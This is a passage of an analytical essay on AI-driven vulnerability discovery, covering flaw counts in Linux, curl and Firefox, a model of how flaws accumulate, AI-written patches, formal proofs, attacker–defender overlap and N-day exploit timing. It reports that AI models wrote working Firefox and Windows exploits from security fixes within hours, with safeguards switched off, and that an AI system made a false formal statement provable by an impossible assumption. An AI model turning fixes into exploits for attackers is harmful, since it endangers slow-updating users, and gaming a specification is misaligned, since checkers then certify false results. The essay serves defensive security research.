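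The team first found around 300 flaws using older GPT models. They attributed the gap with Mythos to its workflow, the way the system divides up and organises the search. After they built similar workflows around three GPT models, the total rose to around 600. They then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and found around 1,000.

So a better harness and some extra training more than tripled the number of flaws that older models found. Even if the 1,000 included all 479 flaws that Mythos found, Mythos had missed more than 500 that less advanced models could find. A search may therefore stop producing results because its workflow has reached its limits, even though many flaws remain.

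The count of 1,000 is uncertain. The students found flaws faster than they could write them up with proposed fixes, so the kernel's developers probably haven't confirmed them all. A loose definition of a vulnerability would inflate the number, as curl's experience with OSS Scanner suggests. The Mythos search may not have covered the whole kernel.

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. People already knew about these flaws, so the number doesn't indicate how many remain undiscovered.

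WeLiveSecurity hopes that discoveries will peak and then fall once AI has worked through the software of the past thirty years, though it admits this may be a dream. Microsoft's monthly updates showed no such peak by July, covering 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. These totals should be read with caution, because only 208 of the 571 in June were Microsoft's own CVE entries.

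### Flaws that cause no crash

Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026, Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented 14, or about 17%. The other 67 were other kinds of mistakes, which tools like AddressSanitizer often miss. If AI searches are much worse at finding these, they could find all the memory flaws and still leave most of the stock of old flaws in place.

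An invariant is a rule that software should always obey, such as the library website's rule that readers can see only their own loans. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI models to find logic flaws, which break such rules. The first, agentic code review, is the guess-and-test search described earlier. In the second, an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue step by step that the code always obeys the invariant, and a step it cannot justify points to a possible flaw. The third combines a model with a fuzzer. The fourth combines a model with symbolic execution, in which a program treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and works out which values would lead to a given result.

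The researchers used 21 bugs that people had found and disclosed between 2016 and 2026. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists nine from the database program SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The model received the code as it was before the fix. It succeeded if it produced an input that made the unfixed version give a different result from the fixed one. Each method had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. In the blind trials, the model had to work out the invariant from the code, while in the informed trials the researchers told it the invariant.

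| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found blind (of 21) | Bugs found when told the invariant (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

With symbolic execution, the model actually spotted 13 of the bugs while reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two of them.

The two best methods found almost everything when they knew the rule and about half or less when they didn't, so the main difficulty was working out what the software was supposed to do. A search may stop finding logic flaws because it has run out of rules to check, even though flaws remain. Similarly, once somebody had written down Bergmann's memory rule for PHP, it exposed a separate serious flaw.

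Newer models are better at working out the rules for themselves. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Each newer model found bugs that the previous one had missed, but Mythos 5.2 still missed six that people had already found.

Several features of the test limit how far the result extends to other software. The sample has only 21 bugs, nine of them from one program. All 21 change what the program returns for some input, which makes them easier to check than a wrong permission in a hospital's records system. The bugs were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate the scores. Undiscovered flaws could be harder to find, since someone has already found each of these.

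The researchers also looked for unknown logic flaws and found some in macOS, the compiler for the Rust programming language, Caliptra (a security component for computer chips), and Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports more than a hundred violations in the verifier. A violation is not necessarily exploitable. But the verifier is meant to keep dangerous code out of the kernel, so developers had good reason to examine it carefully, and they still missed these.

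### Fewer flaws or milder ones

The Firefox figures allow a rough check of Chauvin's guess that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70–80% of the severe flaws. If the 180 high-rated bugs from Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 were 70–80% of the severe ones, between 45 and 77 remained. Counting earlier tools' finds would raise that range somewhat. But by Antipov's account, nearly half of the 76 flaws he reported on 30 September were critical. That is about 35 in one two-week release, and Firefox 159 had 167 more fixes of various kinds. The guess looks too optimistic for Firefox, unless most of the serious flaws were in code written since the spring.

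Chauvin's guess seems to fit Linux even less well, but it covers only severe flaws. If 479 flaws were 70–80% of the total, the kernel would have had between 600 and 680, and the Arizona State team found about 1,000. The team's count probably includes many mild flaws, so it would contradict the guess only if a large share of the extra flaws turned out to be severe.

A baseline in maintained code requires fewer flaws that attackers can use, but not necessarily fewer flaws overall. By that standard, curl may be in good shape despite its record year, because the serious flaw in the October release was only the third that the project had rated high since 2021. A project that finds dozens of trivial flaws and almost no dangerous ones may be near the baseline even as its CVE count climbs.

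But the share of severe flaws can fall without any fall in their number. If one search finds four severe flaws and six mild ones, and the next finds four severe and 36 mild, the severe share drops from 40% to 10% even though both searches found the same number of severe flaws. AI searches that try huge numbers of odd combinations of options will produce this pattern. A more useful measure is how many severe flaws a thorough search finds in code that earlier searches have already covered. If curl's serious flaw was already in the code in May, the search that made curl look nearly clean missed the most important flaw.

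Severity ratings can also change. A mild flaw may become valuable when somebody finds another flaw that completes an exploit chain. PHP2Shell did not look urgent in 2024. As AI makes exploits easier to write, some flaws that projects now file as minor will prove severe.

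## Does new code replace the flaws that are removed?

Removing every old flaw would not keep a program free of flaws for long, because programmers keep changing it. Stenberg says curl's developers merge about 11 changes a day, and any of them can contain a new mistake. The number of flaws in a program therefore depends on how fast developers introduce new ones as well as how fast they remove them.

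### A simple model

Suppose programmers write *b* flaws each quarter. Searches before release catch a share *c* of them, so *b*(1 − *c*) reach the released program. Searches after release then remove a share *r* of all the flaws in it each quarter. The stock stops changing when as many flaws leave as arrive, which happens at:

stock = *b*(1 − *c*) / *r*

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Flaws written per quarter (*b*) | Caught before release (*c*) | Share of stock removed per quarter (*r*) | Stock settles at |
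|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little searching | 100 | 0% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Thorough searching | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| Thorough searching, three times as much code | 300 | 80% | 50% | 120 |

If developers with 1,000 flaws switch to thorough searching, they have 520 after one quarter and 100 after a year. If they reach 40 and then go back to little searching, they have about 370 a year later. Keeping maintained code at a baseline therefore takes continued searching, and the number of flaws at that baseline rises as people write more code. If developers wrote three times as much code, they would have to catch 93% of new flaws before release, instead of 80%, to get back to 40.

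In the model, searches can eventually find every flaw. Suppose instead that no current tool can find two of the 100 flaws written each quarter. These accumulate at eight a year, reaching 40 after five years, as many as all the other remaining flaws combined. They stay in the code until someone has a better tool, and if attackers get that tool first, they can exploit all 40.

### How many flaws AI puts into new code

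AI can improve *c* and *r* by making searches cheap, but it raises *b* if people use it to write more code or if that code has more flaws.

In December 2025 the code-review company CodeRabbit published a comparison of 470 changes to open-source projects, 320 written with AI and 150 apparently by people alone. The AI changes averaged about 10.8 problems and the human ones about 6.5, and some kinds of security problem were up to 2.7 times as common in the AI changes. Most of the problems were not vulnerabilities. CodeRabbit sells the tool that counted them, and people may use AI for different kinds of work than they do without it.

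In 2025, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 programming tasks that could each be solved securely or insecurely. In 45% of the tests, the model's code contained a well-known type of security flaw. Veracode did not give the tasks to human programmers, so its test does not show whether people would have done better. Both studies also predate the models programmers use now.

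AI writes a large and growing share of new code, though nobody has a reliable total. Google's chief executive said in April 2025 that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that its engineers had accepted. In a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reports that coding agents now work in over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. That figure counts any project in which an agent did anything, so it doesn't measure how much code the agents wrote.

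Writing code has also become very cheap. Stenberg describes an AI rewrite of curl in the programming language Rust that reportedly cost $8,600 for 340,000 lines, or about 2.5 cents a line.

If AI doubled the amount of code and each piece had 1.7 times as many flaws, as in CodeRabbit's comparison, *b* would rise from 100 to 340 and the stock from 40 to 136. Developers could bring the stock back to 40 by catching 94% of new flaws before release. A project that runs an AI search on every change may manage that, but a project that uses AI only to write code would end up with far more flaws than before.

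### Fixes that fail or add new flaws

Every fix is also new code. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, reports a test of AI-written fixes for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The flaws were in software such as Linux and Chrome, and fixing each one required changes in several places. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote 540 fixes for every flaw. The researchers varied the instructions and sometimes gave the models wrong information about the cause or the repair. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

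| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most fixes in the last group left at least one way to exploit the original flaw, and these made up 49.3% of the total, according to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. With correct information, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31%, and with wrong information it fell to 15%. More than a third of the fixes that removed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left the code in place.

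The test did not compare the models with humans, and the six flaws were unusually hard to repair. 1Password also acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default tool settings may have limited the models' performance. The results are therefore better evidence about unchecked fixes for difficult flaws than about AI-written fixes in general.

Automatic checks miss many of these failures. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in open-source software. The researchers also tested two AI agents for comparison and manually reviewed the fixes that passed every automatic check. They found that 20 of one agent's 53 fixes were wrong, as were 26 of the other's 57. Most of the contestants' systems did better, and the more accurate ones tended to test each fix against several attacks or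 fuzz the repaired program.

A common mistake was to stop one particular crash without repairing its cause. For example, a fix to the surname program that reserves space for eight letters might reject "Featherstone" but still accept "Butterworth", and a test that tried "Featherstone" again would pass. *P2Patch* (2026) measured how often this happens by continuing to attack a program after an AI system had repaired it. In 41% of runs, the system produced a fix that stopped the original attack but not a later one on the same vulnerability.

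Reviewing fixes by hand is slow. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest, describes reading all 630 AI-written fixes in a later test. At curl, Stenberg found that a few of OSS Scanner's suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but most repairs still took human work. One suggestion would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

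People also write bad fixes. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) studied open-source vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch. Some first patches were incomplete, and others added defects. For example, the first fix for CVE-2018-7191 added a check on device names that created a new vulnerability, which a later patch repaired.

Bad fixes increase the stock of flaws in two ways. If developers try to remove half of the stock each quarter but only half of their fixes work, *r* falls from 50% to 25% and the stock doubles from 40 to 80. If all the fixes work but every ten of them add two new flaws, the net removal rate is 40% and the stock settles at 50. Failed fixes may do more harm than the model predicts, because developers who think a flaw is gone may stop looking for it.

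### Languages that prevent memory errors

Developers can also lower *b* directly by making some kinds of mistake impossible. David Weston, who leads security for AI agents at Microsoft, argued for this at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026), he said there were nine times as many vulnerabilities as in March, and that defenders would lose if they responded to each one with a patch. He recommended memory-safe languages, automated repair and exposing less software to attackers.

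If the surname program were written in a memory-safe language such as Rust, the ninth letter would make it stop with an error instead of overwriting whatever came next in memory. The crash might still annoy users, but an attacker could not use it to take over the machine. But Rust lets programmers switch off some of these protections in marked sections, which need careful review.

The best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their yearly number fell from 223 to fewer than 50. In 2025 their share fell below 20%. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, and it left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws are concentrated in new and recently changed code, so once fewer new ones were added, ordinary fixing gradually reduced the rest. This is what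 the model predicts when *b* falls and *r* stays the same.

Google also estimated in 2025 that its Rust code had more than a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. It had found one such flaw in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. The gap may shrink, because people have searched the older code for much longer.

Other programs, such as curl, have less to gain. Stenberg estimated that 14 of 81 curl vulnerabilities were preventable. Shoshitaishvili, who led the search for Linux kernel flaws with older AI models, spoke at Black Hat about attempts to rewrite important C and C++ libraries in Rust. The research firm Forrester (2026) reports that the bugs "did not disappear", but doesn't say how many remained or what kind they were. If most were logic flaws, the result is consistent with Stenberg's estimate and with Google's figures, which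 count only memory-safety flaws.

A rewrite can also fall behind the original. Stenberg notes that during the roughly three weeks AI agents took to convert curl's C code to Rust, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs that the new version still has. He says the conversion was quick because curl has extensive documentation and thousands of test cases, which most old programs lack. Google's approach of writing new code in a safe language avoids much of this trouble, because that code does not have to reproduce decades of old behaviour.

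### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI is suited to writing these proofs because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

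The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labour. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a small operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C, and experts needed years to prove that it behaves exactly as specified. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

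The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz and already had fuzz targets. The researchers turned 239 of these targets into mathematical statements that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof checker confirmed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

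A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, but there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs under 64 megabytes, and a proof covers them all. While trying to write the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

The guarantee has clear limits:

- It applies only to the code that the fuzz target runs, and many targets reach little of their library.
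- It covers the library compiled as a self-contained program for RISC-V, a type of processor that is much less common than the x86 chips in most computers and servers.
- It does not cover programs that do several things at once in separate threads, or faults in the hardware.
- Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users benefit only after they install it.
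- It does not rule out logic flaws, so the library website that shows readers each other's loans could pass.

Researchers are already working on some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on an x86 processor, including the standard C library it depends on. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published standard, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash.

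Errors can still occur in whatever the proof leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory flaw in the Lean runtime, the software that runs programs written in Lean. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it did not cover the runtime.

Somebody must also state the right rule. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI system that had to express a deliberately wrong calculation in formal language. The calculation started from 3ˣ = 5 and concluded that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, although the right answer is 45. The system declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. A checker would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement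 carefully would notice the problem.

Anthropic's project avoided much of this danger by taking its rules from existing fuzz tests and working on the compiled program instead of an AI's description of it. This is also why the rules are as modest as "never crash". That rule suits almost any program, but rules about who may see a patient's file differ between hospitals. Proofs are therefore most useful for widely used libraries, where one proof protects many users, and least useful for one organisation's settings and custom code.

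Proofs also need maintenance, because each one applies to a single version of the code. curl's developers would have to repeat or adapt a proof about 11 times a day to cover every change. If AI can do this cheaply, proofs could block new memory flaws before release, raising *c* to 100% for the flaws they cover.

### Software made for one user

Schneier suggests that instant software could help defenders. An AI might write a small program to sort a hospital's holiday requests, and the staff could delete it an hour later. Attackers usually cannot get the code to study it for flaws, and any flaw disappears with the program. If every organisation has different programs, an exploit for one will not work on the others, so attackers can no longer spread the work of finding a flaw over many victims.

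But instant software also adds code that nobody has reviewed, often requested by people who know little about security. Schneier concedes that much of it will stay on networks for a long time, and that attackers will be able to examine any programs people upload to shared libraries.

The stock of flaws depends heavily on how long programs last. In the model, it equals the number of new flaws per quarter multiplied by the average time each one survives, which is 1/*r* quarters. Suppose a hospital's staff create programs containing 100 flaws every quarter and nobody searches them for flaws. If the staff delete every program after a day, the hospital has about one flaw at any time. If they keep a tenth of the programs for three years, those alone contain 10 × 12 = 120 flaws.

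Secrecy also protects less against targeted attacks. An intruder inside the hospital's network may be able to read the code, and an AI agent can test a program from outside without seeing its code. Even a short-lived program can do damage if it has an administrator's access to patient records. Programs may also be less varied than they look, since many will use the same libraries and come from the same few models, which may repeat the same mistakes.

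Instant software therefore probably makes mass attacks harder, but it gives a determined attacker more programs to attack in each organisation. A hospital can keep most of the benefit by deleting programs when staff finish with them, giving each one only the access it needs, and using AI to search for flaws in any program that staff keep.

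## Do defenders find the flaws that attackers would use?

Developers can search old and new code thoroughly and still leave attackers with many usable flaws if the two sides find different ones. The overlap is the share of attackers' flaws that defenders have also found. AI improves attackers' searches too, so the overlap has to be high to leave them worse off than before. If the overlap used to be close to zero and attackers now find ten times as many flaws, they are worse off only if defenders have found more than about 90% of those flaws.

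### Rediscovery before AI

Researchers used to study overlap as "rediscovery", largely because governments wanted to know whether a flaw they kept secret would stay secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, gives the closest look inside an attacker's collection. It covers 207 exploits, and the flaws behind them, that a private research group held between 2002 and 2016. Ablon treats the group as a stand-in for a state.

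For each period, Ablon counted how many of the group's secret flaws had become public by the end because someone else had found and disclosed them. Ablon then removed those flaws and added new ones before the next period. In the median one-year period, 5.7% of the flaws became public, and in the median 90-day period, 0.87% did. Flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter more than nine and a half years.

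*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked instead at 2,679 flaws reported in four open-source projects, nearly all rated high or critical severity. The study counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, and 12.7% of the flaws met that definition.

| Collection | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Private group (Ablon) | 207 | 5.7% in the median year |
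| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (Herr and colleagues) | 57 | 3.5% |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different kinds of flaws. The private group collected flaws that a state might use, and about 60% of them were in closed-source software, which is harder for outsiders to study. Herr and colleagues counted any severe bug in open-source code. Fewer people also seem to find the more valuable flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug reports, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one severity level below.

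The two studies also compared different people. Ablon compared one private group with everyone who publishes flaws, while Herr and colleagues compared any reporter with any other. Herr's method misses some flaws that more than one person found, because hardly anyone reports a flaw once the fix is out, and an open-source project may release a fix within a week. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records.

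Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy wanted to know how often an adversary secretly finds the same flaw. For the baseline argument, though, RAND's measure is the right one, because it shows how fast public disclosure depletes a private collection. Before AI, it did so slowly. For example, a group that adds ten flaws a year and loses 5.7% of its stock each year would see its collection level off at about 175. If defenders using AI removed half of the stock each year, it would level off at 20.

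### What duplicate reports show

AI has made it common for people who report flaws to find the same ones. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) on Stenberg's blog. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, attributes duplicates to several people running the same tools. Maintainers can receive reports of the same flaw several days running, according to *New problem*, an article on the Swedish electronics news site etn.se. When Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 reports in November, Stenberg thought that someone else would probably have found those problems anyway.

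This partly supports the baseline argument, because a criminal who runs the same popular tool on curl will probably find flaws that curl's maintainers already know about.

But a maintainer's inbox contains only the flaws that people choose to report, so duplicate reports can be frequent even if attackers hold many flaws that nobody has reported. The number of duplicates can also change for reasons unrelated to how often people find the same flaws. For example, curl now handles many reports in public, so a second finder can see that a flaw has already been reported and decide not to report it again.

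### One project, different finders

AISLE's findings in curl suggest the opposite. AISLE says that its system found six of the 18 flaws curl fixed in June, that the next AI firm found three, and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. One of AISLE's six flaws meant that when a program switched to a different client certificate, which identifies it to a server, curl's library might keep using a connection opened with the old certificate.

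AISLE sells the system, so it has an interest in the comparison. curl's own records list who found each flaw, and at least one entry credits an AISLE researcher, Joshua Rogers. Stenberg's tally of finders also supports the general claim. The credits do not show who else had found a flaw, or would have found it with more searching. AISLE had also been working on curl since the autumn of 2025. Still, a defender who relied only on the Mythos search in May, which found one flaw, would have left several more for an attacker with a system like AISLE's to find.

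### A test with ten models

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this. The researchers work with AISLE and built the test from 95 flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight projects, including curl and OpenSSL. They gave ten cheap models the files that contained each flaw, but no description of it. Five of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Each model searched four times, with and without a short AI-written briefing on the code, and a larger model judged whether its reports described the known flaw.

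With the briefing, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws, and all ten models together found 84. A defender who had used only luna would therefore have found about 77% of the flaws that an attacker with all ten could find, and missed 19. The attacker would not need much money either. Twelve searches divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four searches by luna found 65 for $128.

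An attacker could also gain by running the defenders' own model for longer. On average, one search found only 68% of what the same model found in four, so a defender who stops after one leaves flaws that an attacker could find by paying for three more.

The programming language made a large difference. Together, the ten models found all 24 JavaScript flaws but 36 of the 45 in C, the language of most operating systems and much of the internet's basic software. The typical model found only 14 of the C flaws.

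Attackers and defenders probably find fewer of the same flaws than the test suggests. Real searchers have to decide where to look, and may choose different files. An AI system had already found every flaw in the test, so the test contains none that such systems generally miss. The flaws are also public, so some models' training data may include them.

### Shared blind spots

Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, warns that companies relying on the same few models share the same blind spots, which capable attackers will look for. Sprague recommends checking code with a different model, a different method or a person. As chief executive of HackerOne, which connects companies with human bug hunters, Sprague has a commercial interest in that advice, but HoF-Bench supports part of it. The ten models came from five companies, yet there were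 11 flaws that none of them found. AISLE's own system had found all 11, so a better system could find flaws that all ten models missed.

But an attacker who depends on the same models as defenders has the same blind spots. The danger comes from attackers with something defenders lack, such as a private model, a better harness, expert staff or a much larger budget.

Attackers can also look where defenders' AI tools do not, as Chauvin says they did with fuzzing. They might run the popular models first, assume that defenders will soon find the same flaws, and spend their effort looking for others. Defenders could then find many of the flaws that attackers find, but few of the ones attackers keep.

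*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to explain where hackers search for flaws. In the model, "good" hackers report the flaws they find and "bad" ones exploit or sell them. Each hacker picks a system, and the chance of being first to find its flaw depends on the hacker's skill relative to others searching there. Both kinds are equally skilled, but bad hackers usually gain more from finding a flaw, and closed systems are harder to examine than open ones.

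Suppose that examining a closed program takes $5,000 worth of work, and that a hacker can expect $3,000 from reporting a flaw or $50,000 from selling it. Only hackers willing to sell flaws will look for them. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

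In the model, each additional searcher also makes a system less attractive to the others. That fits Chauvin's observation, since attackers have less reason to search curl when hundreds of people are already doing so. By making searches cheaper, AI should bring more good hackers to every kind of software, including closed programs. Curl kept receiving good reports in large numbers after it stopped paying for them on 1 February 2026.

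### How long the head start lasted

Project Glasswing was meant to increase the overlap between the flaws defenders find and those attackers would use, by letting defenders search first. Besides the organisations it selected, Anthropic offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), a blog post that quotes Stenberg. The head start lasted until attackers had a comparable model, but that date is hard to determine because models catch up at different speeds on different tasks.

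In May, about a month after Anthropic presented Mythos's first results, other models still seemed to be behind. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a test on six flaws linked to Mythos, in which the models knew which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The sample is very small, and the researchers warn that the public evidence does not separate a model's ability from the money spent on searching.

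By late July, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash could find 62 of the 95 flaws in HoF-Bench when given the right files. The Mythos test results are closer to this than they look, because that test involved low-level C code. GPT-5.5's score of two out of six on it is about the same as the 31% of C flaws that the typical HoF-Bench model found.

A well-organised search can make up for a weaker model, as the Arizona State team's search of the Linux kernel showed. Defenders' head start over a skilled team was therefore probably a few months at most, and for some flaws they may have had none. It may have lasted longer against an ordinary criminal who had one cheap model and didn't know which file to search.

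Open-weight models also let attackers search for flaws in private. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses as evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. But a company can observe only what happens on its own service, so an attacker who runs DeepSeek V4 Flash on rented machines may go unnoticed. Hosted versions of the five open-weight models in HoF-Bench cost only 3 to 15 cents per million input tokens (roughly, the word fragments a model reads).

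States may secretly have stronger models. They can also do more with minor flaws. Herr and colleagues expect an intelligence agency to have the engineers to combine several minor flaws into a working exploit, while less capable groups may have to wait for a flaw they can use immediately. Leaving minor flaws unfixed therefore helps states more than it helps criminal gangs.

But defenders' searches can also remove flaws that states collected years ago. If such flaws still last 6.9 years on average, many collected before 2026 are in use today. A new search of old code might find them even if the state has a better model than the defenders.

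### Measuring the overlap

The HoF-Bench comparison found an overlap of 77%, and the available evidence does not show one of 90%. At 77%, attackers who found ten times as many flaws as before would still have more than twice as many after defenders fixed the shared ones. The overlap may well be higher on a project like curl or Firefox, where many people search with different tools. It is probably much lower where one maintainer has run one model once. The baseline argument is therefore plausible for heavily searched software but weak for other software, even if it is maintained.

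A better test would use zero-days that attackers have exploited. Google counted 90 of these in 2025. For each new one, researchers could run the defenders' usual AI search on the whole program as it was before the fix, with no hints and with a model whose training ended before the flaw became public. The share of flaws found would directly estimate the overlap between what defenders find and what attackers use, although it would leave out flaws exploited by attackers nobody has detected.

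Software makers could also publish whether they already had a report of a flaw when attackers began using it. PHP already had a report of PHP2Shell at that point, so that flaw would count towards the overlap even though the fix came too late for some victims.

Repeating RAND's study would cover some of the attackers who never get caught. A group with a private collection of flaws could count how many become public each year, as Ablon did. If AI searches are using up attackers' supply of flaws, the yearly rate should now be far above the 5.7% Ablon found.

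## Do fixes reach the systems people run?

Even if defenders find every flaw that attackers would use, a fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. Releasing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. People who update quickly are safer, but those who update late can be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw.

### Who gains and who loses from a fix

In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals use the same appointment software, and one gang knows of a flaw in it. The gang breaks into ten of the hospitals every year. The software's maker then finds the flaw with an AI search and releases a fix, which 900 hospitals install within days. The other 100 now face every criminal who can work out the flaw from the fix. If criminals break into 30 of them the next year, the yearly number of victims triples.

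The fix may still be worthwhile. The private flaws that Ablon studied stayed secret for almost seven years on average, and in seven years the gang would have broken into 70 hospitals. But if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, releasing the fix caused all 30 break-ins. The harm also depends on how many hospitals update late. If only ten did, the same rate of attack would produce three victims.

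People who update late can remain targets for a long time. Security Affairs (2025) described mass exploitation of a PHP flaw catalogued the year before, with many of the victims in Japan.

### From a fix to a working exploit

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. A 2020 Mandiant analysis, cited in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), found that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much of this delay remains when an AI model develops the exploit.

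The experiment used 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model received the change to the source code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix. It first had to find an input that crashed only the old copy, then turn the crash into an exploit that could read a protected file. Mythos Preview found the crash for 14 of the 18 fixes and wrote exploits for eight, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote exploits for two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours.

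Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive it. For these 18 fixes, the median gap between the public change and the release was 19 days, during which even careful users could not install the fix. Mozilla has since started releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

The second test used 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview had to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine, and it succeeded with eight of the flaws for $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of them.

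These exploits are only parts of an attack. The Firefox test covered only part of the browser, so a real attacker would also need to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account. Attackers must also find victims and avoid detection. The researchers switched off the safeguards that stop Anthropic's public models from helping with such work.

Attackers can sometimes use an exploit that someone else has published. In April 2026 the company behind cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, privately warned hosting companies about a flaw. According to rfxn (2026), a working exploit was public about 27 hours later.

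### From a fix to an installed update

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, is among the faster ways to update an organisation's computers. Xiao and colleagues say it typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices, and forces a restart on day 11. Many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix. The table shows how long a computer is exposed if attackers have an exploit 30 days after the fix is released, as was once common, or half a day after.

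| Update installed | Days exposed, exploit after 30 days | Days exposed, exploit after half a day |
|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 0 | 6.5 |
| After 11 days | 0 | 10.5 |
| After 60 days | 30 | 59.5 |
| Never | All after day 30 | Almost all |

Faster exploits therefore make the most difference to organisations that used to update quickly enough, because the slowest were already exposed. A company that updated within 11 days had no exposure under the old timing and is now exposed for a week and a half.

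### The repair queue

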